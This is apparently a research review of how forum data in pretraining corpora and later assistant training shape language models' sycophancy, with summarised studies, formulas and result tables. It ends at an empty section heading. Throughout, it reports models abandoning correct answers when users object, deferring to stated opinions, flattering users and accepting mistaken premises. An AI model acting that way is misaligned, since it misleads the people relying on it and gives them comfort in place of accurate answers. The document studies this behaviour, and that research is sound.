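Soldaini and colleagues tested three ways of storing forum threads as training documents for Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its first OLMo models. The first stored each post and comment as a separate document. The second joined comments from the same thread into a dialogue but kept the opening post separate. The third put the post and all its comments into one document, with indentation to show who was replying to whom. For each format, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on up to 150 billion tokens and compared the results on standard benchmarks.

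Isolated posts and comments gave the best scores, so Dolma uses that format. Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the other formats scored lower because of the threads' artificial layout or the short, repeated comments in them, but they left this for later work. They tested the formats on eight sets of questions, on subjects such as elementary science and everyday situations, and the model ranked a fixed set of possible answers to each question. None of these tests measures how a model responds to a vague message, so the format that scored best could still be a poor one for conversation.

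The choice matters because of what the model can see when it predicts a reply. If the post is in the same document, the penalty for the reply is

−log P(reply | post)

and training improves the model's sense of which replies follow which posts. If the comment stands alone, the penalty is

−log P(reply)

and the post plays no part. Somebody may have written the comment in answer to a clear question, a muddled one or an insult, but the model has no way to tell. A comment stored without its post cannot teach a model how to answer that post.

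This undermines part of the imitation view for models trained on Dolma's Reddit data. They couldn't have learned from that data that confusing posts get confident replies, because the posts and replies never appear together. They could still have learned a confident tone, since many of the isolated comments give opinions and advice as if the matter were already understood, and a model might later use that tone when it responds to a user. But this would be a weaker kind of imitation, and the model would have to learn when to answer from some other source.

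Dolma's filters also remove most clarifying questions. Soldaini and colleagues adapted the filters that Henderson and colleagues had used to prepare Reddit for chatbots, but raised the minimum length of a comment from nine characters to 500. The question "What device is it, and what happens when you switch it on?" has fewer than 60 characters. The questions that Stewart and Mihalcea collected averaged about 14 words, so a comment that only asks a question would almost never be long enough. A question inside a long comment would be kept, but without the post it refers to.

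For its OPT models, Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut the Reddit data by 66%, according to Soldaini and colleagues. Selecting the longest chain might favour clarifying questions, since a question that gets a reply makes the chain longer, while a good answer may end it. It would equally favour arguments, which can go on much longer.

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a way to keep a conversation's whole tree of replies in the training data. Falcon is a family of open models with up to 180 billion parameters, and 5% of its training mix is conversation, from sources including Reddit, Stack Overflow and the technology forum Hacker News. The method relies on the attention mask, which determines which earlier tokens the model can use when it predicts the next one.

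A forum post might get two replies. One person asks "which device?" and the poster answers "a phone". Another person writes "rebuild the index cache". The Falcon team writes out the thread one branch at a time, with the post first, then the question, the poster's answer and the advice. A mask hides the question and answer when the model predicts the advice, because they belong to a different branch. Without it, the advice would look like a reply to "a phone". Each token's position number also follows the depth of the tree, so both replies appear to come directly after the post. This lets the model learn from every branch without the post being repeated for each one.

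This format preserves the link that Dolma's breaks, and a model trained on it can learn how often people ask and how often they answer. However, the mask can hide information that a replier used. If the person giving the advice had read "a phone" in the other branch, the model sees only a vague post and a specific answer, as in The Pile. The Falcon team reports that brief experiments found no improvement on tasks without worked examples. As with Dolma, this leaves open whether the format affects how a model handles confusion.

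### Whole web pages, votes and rankings

Forum threads also appear in the general web crawl, which makes up most of both Dolma and Falcon's training mix. A crawled page from a support forum may contain the post, the requests for detail, the poster's responses and the eventual answer, in order. If so, a model could learn to ask clarifying questions from these pages even when the specially prepared Reddit or Stack Exchange data contains none. It could also learn to answer hastily from them, so the broken-up threads in Dolma's Reddit data don't rule out the imitation view for models trained on the whole corpus.

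Cleaning may also remove clarifying questions from these pages. Dolma's web pipeline removes paragraphs that exactly repeat one elsewhere in the data, and it treats any text that ends in a line break as a paragraph. This mainly removes menus and standard notices, but clarifying questions are often worded identically, while answers usually differ. If "Which version are you using?" appears on its own line on a thousand pages, the rule could delete nearly every copy and keep the answers. The questions would be more likely to survive on sites that print the writer's name and the date on the same line.

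Developers also use votes to select forum text. Dolma drops Reddit comments with a score below three, and The Pile keeps only answers with at least three upvotes. The Common Pile keeps less popular answers but puts the accepted one first and ranks the rest by votes. These rules probably favour direct answers over questions, because a good answer helps everyone who later finds the page, while a question such as "which device?" helps only the people in that thread. Soldaini and colleagues also note that comments deep in a thread tend to have lower scores, and that is where a poster's response to a question would be.

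Votes do not seem to work against corrections in the same way. The corrections that Yu and colleagues found were all in the most upvoted comment, so a filter based on votes would tend to keep them. Like answers, corrections are also usually long enough to pass a length filter and make sense to later readers. If the imitation view is right, a base model trained on filtered forum text should therefore be better at challenging a false premise than at asking for missing information.

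## Whether models defer to mistaken users before assistant training

Corrections in upvoted forum replies could teach a base model to challenge a mistaken user. The assistant-training view also implies that a base model should mostly not defer, since no rater has yet rewarded it for agreeing. If base models already defer to mistaken users, pretraining must be part of the cause, though forum text may not be.

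*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a long-running dispute over whether models defer to users before assistant training. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that a user stated, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and found that instruction tuning strengthened it. But nostalgebraist reran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

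Three studies from late 2026 test open models at successive stages of training. All three find that some deference appears before post-training, but they differ on how much and what triggers it.

### How far a claim moves an answer

A model may change its answer because it gives the user's claim a lot of weight, or because it was barely sure of the answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate these causes. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, once with the question alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to each letter.

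Let â be the model's own answer and x the option that the added sentence s names. Then

gap₀ = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x)

gap(s) = log p(â | s) − log p(x | s)

push = gap₀ − gap(s)

Here p₀ is a probability without the sentence, and p(· | s) is a probability with it. The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the named option, and the push is how much the sentence reduces that lead. A flip occurs when the named option becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as gap₀.

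Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2. Its gap is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. After the user suggests B, the model gives C 0.3 and B 0.5. The gap is now ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, so the push is 1.61 and the model's answer changes to B. A more confident model starts with 0.9 for C and 0.05 for B, a gap of 2.89. The same push reduces its gap to 1.28, so C is still 3.6 times as probable as B and the model still answers C. The user's suggestion multiplied the ratio of B's probability to C's by five in both models, but only the first would be classed as sycophantic in a study that counted changed answers.

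This distinction matters because post-training makes models much firmer in their answers. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it widened the gap between a model's top answer and the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty. On MMLU, the post-trained models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.89, though they were right only 57% to 71% of the time. When a user suggested a wrong answer, they changed their answers less often than their base models did, but the suggestion moved them toward the wrong answer at least as much.

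Every base model moved towards the option that the user named. The ranking of speakers and wordings by how much they moved a model was also much the same in the base models as in their descendants. For example, a professor's statement moved the base models more than one from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted moved them more than one who hedged. The researchers made ten such comparisons in each lineage on each of four datasets, and the direction was the same for the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases, so post-training did not create this ranking.

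But "deference" may be too strong a word for much of what the base models did. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, yet across the checkpoints it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the professor's or the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of this bare mention, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. The unreliable stranger's opinion had about the same effect as the mention. After post-training, the effects of the professor's and the user's opinions were two to four units above that of the mention in three of the lineages, while the models built on Llama 3.1 stayed close to their base model.

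A base model could learn this weak deference from almost any text, even without hasty forum replies. When a document states that the answer is B, the rest of the document probably treats B as the answer, so a good text predictor should raise the probability of B. Increasing model size doesn't seem to remove the deference, which was no smaller in models with 70 or 72 billion parameters.

### Objections after the model has answered

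The results were different when the user objected to an answer that the model had already given. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no other option. They sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. Llama 3.1's and Mistral's base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in any fifth. Qwen2.5's base model gave up more than 20% in each of the two fifths it held least firmly. All three gave up almost none of their firmest answers.

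The post-trained models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers, and Llama 3.1 abandoned nearly all of them. Even among the fifth of answers they held most firmly, the post-trained models abandoned between 6% and 52%. Each abandoned answers more often than its base model did when the answers were held equally firmly. The finding about base models comes from only three models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter once the conversation reached a second turn.

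Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was enough to make models defer to mistaken users. In the Tülu 3 lineage, which starts from Llama 3.1's base model, the SFT checkpoint deferred most often, and preference optimization then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. These results support the general view that assistant training produces deference, but not the narrower claim that raters' preference for agreement is the main cause.

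When the user's reply named a wrong option instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question had changed only 12% to 52% of answers. Most of these models abandoned their most confident answers nearly as readily as their least confident ones. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would be harder to sway when it was confident. The released Qwen2.5 was an exception and kept about three quarters of its most confident answers. Among the base models, Mistral never abandoned its most confident answers, but Llama 3.1 abandoned about half of its answers regardless of confidence. So a base model can also defer to a mistaken user in conversation, at least when the user supplies an answer to switch to.

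### When giving way first appears

If pretraining teaches models to defer to users, checkpoints from the middle of pretraining might show when it happens. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. They used short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves and ran every account with both "wrong" and "acceptable". The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

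This design yields two measures. Capitulation is the extra chance that the model drops the planted verdict because of pressure:

capitulation = (flip rate after an opposing opinion) − (flip rate after the neutral remark)

Deference is half the change in the probability of "wrong" when the user calls the action wrong instead of acceptable, so its maximum is 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, capitulation was 0.54 and deference was 0.42. Switching the user's opinion therefore changed the probability of "wrong" by 84 percentage points on average.

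The neutral remark is an important control because a model that often changes its answer will seem to give in to pressure even when the pressure has no effect. At the end of Olmo 3's first pretraining stage, the model dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after the user only mentioned looking at the question again that evening.

The timing varied between lineages. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first public checkpoint and showed no clear trend over the next 52 checkpoints. In Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed low through 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, even though the pretraining mix included some instruction-style text, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during SFT.

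The jump in Olmo 3 may therefore come from instruction examples and not from raw web text, but midtraining changed several kinds of data at once, so the timing doesn't prove that the instructions caused it. Huang and Cai also measured deference when the user gave an opinion in the first message, before the model had given a verdict. That was about 0.33 both before and after the instruction data was added, so the model had evidently learned it earlier. This fits Yao and colleagues' distinction between following a claim in the prompt and retreating from an answer in conversation.

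Bare challenges had less effect than opposing opinions early in Olmo 3's midtraining. Capitulation to them rose from −0.03 to 0.17 between steps 2,000 and 4,000. "Are you sure?" alone caused almost no more capitulation than the neutral remark at any point in training, so the effect came from blunter lines such as "I'm certain your answer is not right".

Later training raised capitulation in some models and lowered it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median change between the base and released models was 0.11. Post-training lowered capitulation in Olmo 3 7B's ordinary assistant and raised it in the version that writes out its reasoning. On a separate set of factual claims, Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model had a capitulation rate of 0.06, and three assistants that different developers built on it had rates of 0.12 to 0.25. But the 70-billion-parameter base model had a rate of 0.20,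 and the three assistants built on it had lower rates, from 0.09 to 0.16.

Huang and Cai also examined which accounts made a model give way, and found that its base model predicted this poorly. After accounting for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure, they measured how much the checkpoint's pattern of yielding reduced the remaining prediction error. The reduction was 3% for the typical base model. For Tülu 3 8B, it was 85% using the model's own preference-optimization checkpoint and 19% using a sibling from the same base model. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the flip rate from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, a Llama-based assistant, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own assistant.

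Post-training therefore largely determines where an assistant defers to mistaken users, even when its base model already deferred often. Five Olmo 3 models that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning kept more of the base model's pattern. Using that pattern to predict theirs removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error. A habit from pretraining may survive more easily in such models than in ordinary assistants.

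### Agreement, comfort and accepted premises

Both of those studies scored only the letter or verdict a model gave, so they can't show whether a base model would accept a mistaken premise and build on it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) judged whole replies on three benchmarks at each main training stage of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

SycEval contradicts a model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer. In Perez and colleagues' opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks for the model's view. A score of 50% means the model agrees and disagrees with the user equally often. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, the protection of a user's self-image, in replies to requests for advice and to statements full of assumptions. In the table, higher scores mean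 more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
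| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. This weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument that models become sycophantic because raters prefer agreement. Much of the SFT data came from frontier models already trained with preference optimization, so raters' preferences could reach a new model through its SFT examples. In Olmo 3, the largest increase on the opinion test came from the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't use raters' preferences.

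On the opinion questions, all three base models agreed with the user about 71% of the time, which supports Perez and colleagues over nostalgebraist, at least for these models. It remains unclear why OpenAI's older base models behaved differently. The distinction between prompts and conversations doesn't explain it, because both earlier studies put the user's opinion and the question in the same message.

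In every model, SFT lowered the SycEval rate on mathematics and raised it on medicine, a difference the overall scores hide. In Tülu 3, the rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6% on mathematics and rose from 61.2% to 79.6% on medicine. The SFT mixes contain a lot of worked mathematics, which may have made the models firmer in that subject alone. If so, the apparent improvement is partly what Yao and colleagues warn about, a larger gap without a smaller push.

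ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring sycophantic elaboration. GPT-4o judged whether each reply comforted the user emotionally (validation), avoided giving direct guidance (indirectness), or accepted the user's premise without challenging it (framing). The next table gives the results for 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. It counts only the models' coherent replies, but all the crowdsourced human answers that come with the benchmark.

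| Writer | Validation | Indirectness | Accepts framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, base | 36.9% | 36.9% | 90.7% |
| SmolLM3, SFT | 80.9% | 87.6% | 91.3% |
| SmolLM3, final | 74.2% | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| Olmo 3, base | 47.1% | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Olmo 3, SFT | 84.1% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| Olmo 3, final | 88.4% | 89.5% | 82.1% |
| Tülu 3, base | 43.9% | 45.5% | 92.4% |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 64.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
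| Tülu 3, final | 60.1% | 93.6% | 95.9% |
| People | 19.3% | 18.7% | 63.3% |

The models already accepted the user's framing before SFT, though SFT made them much more comforting and much less direct. The overall ELEPHANT score obscures this because only one of its four components concerns framing. Preference optimization made Olmo 3 challenge premises more often. On posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, Olmo 3 also accepted the poster's framing less often after preference optimization (70.3% of its coherent replies) than after SFT (87.7%).

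This is the best evidence so far that accepting a premise begins in pretraining. Assistant training doesn't easily explain why a model that no rater has influenced behaves this way. Simple imitation of forum replies doesn't fit the result either. People accepted the framing in 63.3% of their answers to the advice requests and 64.6% of their answers to the Reddit posts, so a model that copied people like these should challenge the user far more often. The model may accept the premise because that is the most likely way to continue a text that has just asserted it.

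The base models' figures are less reliable than the others because only 15% to 48% of their replies, depending on the model and dataset, were coherent and addressed the user's situation. Selecting those replies could favour ones that go along with the user. It did raise the rate of accepted framing on the advice requests, but the rate across all replies was still 80% to 86%, well above the human rate. Accepting a user's framing isn't always a mistake, since many people who ask for advice describe their situation accurately.

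Another part of ELEPHANT can badly misrepresent a base model. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on those Reddit posters, SmolLM3's base model cleared 0.2% of them and Olmo 3's cleared 99.7%. Each model gave almost every post the same label regardless of its content, so these rates are not evidence that the first is harsh or the second sycophantic.

### Why the studies disagree about base models

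On SycEval, base models abandoned correct answers after 59% to 78% of the rebuttals. When Yao and colleagues had a user object with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most of the base models they could test abandoned no more than 20% of their correct answers. The difference between the objections probably explains much of this gap. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, and some also claim expertise, give a false justification or cite an invented paper. The objection Yao and colleagues used doesn't suggest another answer.

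Both studies tested the 8-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3.1, from which Tülu 3 was built. It abandoned its answer after 59.0% of the SycEval rebuttals. In Yao and colleagues' conversations, it abandoned at most 20% of its answers when the user only objected, but about half when the user named an alternative. For this model, whether the user names an answer explains most of the apparent contradiction.

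SycEval also mixes two situations that Yao and colleagues treat separately. Half of its rebuttals follow the model's answer, and the other half come before the question, as a note stating what the answer is. These notes test deference to a claim in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues found in every base model. When the rebuttal followed an answer, the base model had to continue text that ended with the heading "Revised Answer:". A good text predictor will predict a different answer after that heading, even if it has no tendency to please anyone.

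The scoring also differs. Yao and colleagues compared the probabilities of a few letters, so they could detect a small shift towards the user's option. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge written replies, and counted any change from a correct answer to an incorrect one as sycophancy, whether or not the model had adopted the user's answer. SycEval has no neutral follow-up to show how often answers would have changed anyway, and Huang and Cai's results suggest that a base model's answers could often do so.

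These differences don't fully explain the conflicting results. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a bare challenge, and Gupta and colleagues, who conclude that base models "barely cave". Huang and Cai planted the first answer, which gave their models less basis for keeping it than models that had produced their own. A base model has no settled role as an assistant, and small changes in the formatting of the exchange can change what kind of text it predicts next.

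### Whether Reddit text resembles sycophancy inside a model

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible. As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took 450 items from the opinion test and compared the activations for the answer that agreed with the user with those for the answer that disagreed. The average difference gives a "sycophancy direction", much like the persona vectors that other researchers have traced through pretraining. They then scored each training text x by

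s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v

where ā(x) is the text's average activation, μ is the average over all the training data they scored for that model, and v is the direction, scaled to length one. A positive score means that the text lies further along the direction than the average training text does. For chat data, the score covers only the assistant's words.

The rewritten Reddit questions in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, called "Reddit to flashcards", had the lowest score of the 54 datasets tested for that model, at −0.104. A collection of science-heavy web pages scored almost the same, at −0.102, and Wikipedia scored −0.096. This result is only weak evidence about forum conversation, because the rewriting had removed most of the conversation from the data.

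So the researchers also scored about 1,000 pairs of human replies from Stanford Human Preferences, the dataset based on Reddit votes. The table compares these pairs with the post-training data.

| Model | Preferred Reddit replies | Other Reddit replies | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −0.114 | −0.120 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Olmo 3 | −0.155 | −0.165 | +0.052 | +0.066 |
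| Tülu 3 | −0.142 | −0.149 | +0.014 | +0.001 |

The reply Reddit users preferred scored higher on the sycophancy direction in only about 52% of pairs, barely more than half. The average difference within a pair was between 0.006 and 0.010, compared with 0.020 to 0.025 in the data used for the models' own preference optimization. On this measure, Reddit voters reward sycophancy less than the judges used to build that data do.

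The comparison within pairs is more trustworthy than the low scores themselves, because people wrote the Reddit replies while models wrote much of the post-training data, and Yang and colleagues warn that this difference in style shifts the scores. The direction also responds to more than sycophancy. In Olmo 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of math problems about invented characters. A typical example calculates how much a farmer's cows weigh and contains no flattery.

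Adding the direction to a model's activations tests whether the direction affects behaviour. On 20 prompts that invited flattery or agreement, this raised SmolLM3's sycophancy from 23.0 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale, and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8. Olmo 3's rose only from 27.2 to 28.0, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2. The flashcard result comes from Olmo 3, the model with the weakest evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

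Even a perfect sycophancy score for a text wouldn't show what a model learns from it. It would also miss much of the behavior the imitation view is about. The stranger who tells the poster to rebuild an index cache is neither flattering them nor endorsing their theory about the battery. That reply could score low for sycophancy and still teach a model to answer posts it doesn't understand.

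## What happens when forum text is removed or reweighted

The direct way to find out what forum text teaches a model is to train one model with the text and one without it, which is called a data ablation. In a good ablation, both models have the same architecture, training settings, number of training tokens and post-training. Ideally, researchers train each version several times, because two runs on identical data can behave slightly differently.

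The replacement text matters as much as the text removed. If researchers swap forum threads about phones for encyclopedia articles about rivers, the new training data contains less conversation and less text about phones. Either difference might change how the model responds to "it stopped working after the update." Tutorials about phones would be a better replacement because they keep the subject and change the format.

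Clarifying questions are also so rare that small effects are hard to detect. In the emotional-support conversations that Shaikh and colleagues used, Llama's base model asked a clarifying question in about 3% of its messages. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 3,800 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 3% to 2%.

Without an ablation, comparing existing models cannot show whether forum text makes them defer to users. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists half of the data for Google's PaLM as dialogue, which includes forums and social media, and lists no dialogue for OpenAI's GPT-3. Wei and colleagues found that large base versions of PaLM deferred to users, while nostalgebraist found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models. This pattern fits the imitation view, but GPT-3's web pages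 may also have included forums, and the two models differ in size, in their share of text in other languages and in much else that could explain the result.

Attribution methods estimate how much each document influenced a trained model. They avoid comparing unlike models, but they can mislead when many documents have the same effect. If a thousand threads each make a model more likely to answer hastily, deleting one changes almost nothing, and an estimate for that thread doesn't show what removing all thousand would do.

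### Removing sources from The Pile

Longpre and colleagues sorted the sources in The Pile into nine groups. They pretrained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on all nine groups and nine more models that each left out a different group. All ten trained for the same number of steps, so the nine models saw more of the remaining text. They then fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a set of questions with short answers, and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets.

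The forum text is spread across several groups. "Social" mixes the technology forum Hacker News with chat logs, company emails, European Parliament proceedings and subtitles. Stack Exchange is in a group with computer code and mathematics. "OpenWeb" consists of pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts, and the general web crawl presumably also contains forum pages.

The table gives percentage changes relative to the model trained on all the data. The last column is a combined measure of how often a model wrote toxic text, so a negative number there is an improvement.

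| Group removed | Data left | Academic questions | Common sense | All questions | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 98.8% | +3.5 | −3.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Code and mathematics, with Stack Exchange | 80.9% | +1.2 | −5.8 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| OpenWeb | 93.1% | +0.6 | −5.8 | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| Books | 93.1% | −1.6 | −6.5 | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| Legal | 91.0% | +0.8 | −2.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Academic | 87.1% | +2.2 | −1.1 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
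| Web crawl | 73.1% | −5.9 | −8.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |

Removing either group with labelled forum text made almost no difference to the overall score. The common sense score fell 3.5% without the Social group, but it fell whichever of the nine groups was removed, even court filings and patents, so the drop doesn't show that conversation in particular teaches common sense. Longpre and colleagues conclude that variety helps and recommend using as many sources as possible. The model trained on everything may instead have done well on these questions by chance. Each condition was run only once, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

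Removing a source may not reveal its effect if other sources contain similar text. When Longpre and colleagues removed academic papers, scores on academic questions rose slightly, but when they removed the web crawl, scores fell by 5.9%. They suggest that the crawl, OpenWeb and books already cover academic subjects widely. The habits found in forum replies could also appear in several sources, so finding no effect from removing Stack Exchange wouldn't show that forum text in general has no effect.

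Toxicity is the only measure in this experiment that concerns how a model behaves rather than what it knows. The researchers had the pretrained models continue prompts, without fine-tuning them first, and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. Books and OpenWeb contributed far more to toxicity than the Social group did, which is a reason not to guess a source's effect from its reputation. The result doesn't contradict Roller and colleagues' finding that a chatbot trained on Reddit picked up offensive language there, because the Social group has no Reddit threads and supplied only about 1% of the data.

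### Changing the share of forum pages

Most forum text in a modern corpus comes from the web crawl, where it is unlabeled. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The format "Comment Section" covers discussion forums such as Reddit, as well as comments on articles and blogs. "Q&A Forum" covers sites with an explicit question-and-answer layout, such as Quora and Stack Exchange. In a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens, comment sections made up 8.3% and Q&A forums 0.8%. Each page gets only one format label, so comments under a long news story may count as part of a news article.

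Wettig and colleagues then looked for the mixture of formats that would most improve scores on two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, the second of which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They trained 512 very small models on random mixtures and measured how well each predicted the correct answers. They then fitted a statistical model to these results to predict the score of any mixture, and used it to search for the best one. The table gives the share of forum text in the resulting mixtures and in the pages that two widely used quality filters select from the same corpus.

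| Mixture | Comment sections | Q&A forums | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 8.3% | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| Best predicted for MMLU | 8.7% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Best predicted for HellaSwag | 4.8% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Best predicted for both | 6.2% | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 4.4% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 12.4% | 2.6% | 15.0% |

A model with about 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the mixture chosen for both MMLU and HellaSwag, averaged 53.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for the original mixture. MMLU rose from 30.3% to 31.7% and HellaSwag from 57.5% to 60.9%. SocialIQA, which tests understanding of people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.4%.

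The researchers reweighted all 24 formats together, so none of these changes can be attributed to forum text. Tutorials went from 3.6% of the mixture to 20.3%, and academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9%. The total share of forum text hardly changed, and within it the search mainly replaced some open discussion with question-and-answer pages. Wettig and colleagues caution that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models.

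The weights show how much the value of forum text depends on the test. Q&A forums got three times their natural share when the target was MMLU, but about 0.6 times that share when it was HellaSwag. A developer who tunes a corpus with such benchmarks therefore also decides how many forum replies the model is trained on, without considering what those replies teach it about conversation.

A quality filter can have the same side effect. DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and it raised the share of forum text from 9.1% to 15.0%. By this filter's standard, forum pages evidently resemble an assistant's conversations more than the average web page does. The resemblance makes it more plausible that a model would draw on forum replies when it acts as an assistant, but doesn't show that it does.

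### Influence scores for forum text

*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) combined WebOrganizer's labels with attribution to find which parts of Olmo 3's training data support which abilities. Crossing 24 topics with 24 formats gives 576 groups, such as Q&A forums about social life. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, about 5.7 million in total.

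Their method uses gradients. A document's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change for the model to predict that document better, and a test question with its correct answer has a gradient too. The influence of document d on question q is, in simplified form,

s(d, q) = g(d) · g(q)

where g is the gradient, compressed and scaled to a standard length. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document should make the correct answer more likely, and the score is positive. If they point in opposite directions, the score is negative. Matlin and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, then expressed each average as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for that benchmark.

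They compared SocialIQA with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and with the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU. The groups that helped most on SocialIQA were noticeably different from those that helped most on the other three. SocialIQA's top 20 included Q&A forums about social life (9th), Q&A forums about fashion and beauty (13th) and comment sections about art and design (17th). No forum group was in the top 20 for MMLU's social-science questions, where the most helpful groups included documentation, legal notices and academic writing.

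However, forum text did not help consistently. Averaged over topics, customer support was the most helpful format for SocialIQA, and comment sections were the least helpful for ARC-Challenge. Q&A forums about travel had negative scores on all six of a further set of benchmarks, which included tests of social bias, negotiation and moral judgement. A thread's subject seems to matter a great deal, so "forum text" may be too broad a category to have a single effect.

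The score also measures the average influence of a group's documents, rather than how much the group taught the model overall. Because each group was sampled equally, the score doesn't reflect how often the model saw each kind of text. SocialIQA's top group by far, at 16 standard deviations above the mean, was customer support about literature, which Matlin and colleagues describe as short book-club questions and answers. The full corpus has only about 34,000 such documents out of more than a billion classified.

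The researchers used machine unlearning to check whether these scores reflected cause and effect. Unlearning is extra training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to leave its other abilities intact. For each topic, they had Olmo 3's base model unlearn the documents with the most influence on a benchmark, then compared the damage with the damage from unlearning random documents on the same topic.

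On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents clearly did more damage than unlearning random ones. The evidence for such a difference was weak on MMLU's STEM questions, and there was no significant difference on its social-science questions. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage. These tests compared documents within topics, so they don't show whether the forum format itself mattered, even for SocialIQA.

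Another of their tests shows that influence scores can be a poor guide to causal effects. Making the model unlearn text about social life reduced its accuracy on tests of hints, faux pas and puzzling stories by about 12 percentage points on the main measure, relative to a control. No other topic had a larger effect, yet this topic's influence score was only middling. Across topics, the ranking by influence score was essentially unrelated to the ranking by lost accuracy.

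Unlearning gives more direct evidence than attribution but weaker evidence than an ablation. It alters a finished model, whereas an ablation shows what the model would have learned if other text had replaced the forum text. SocialIQA is also only loosely related to whether a model answers confidently when confused. A model can judge well how a frustrated poster feels and still not notice that the post never names the device.

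### Whether habits from pretraining survive post-training

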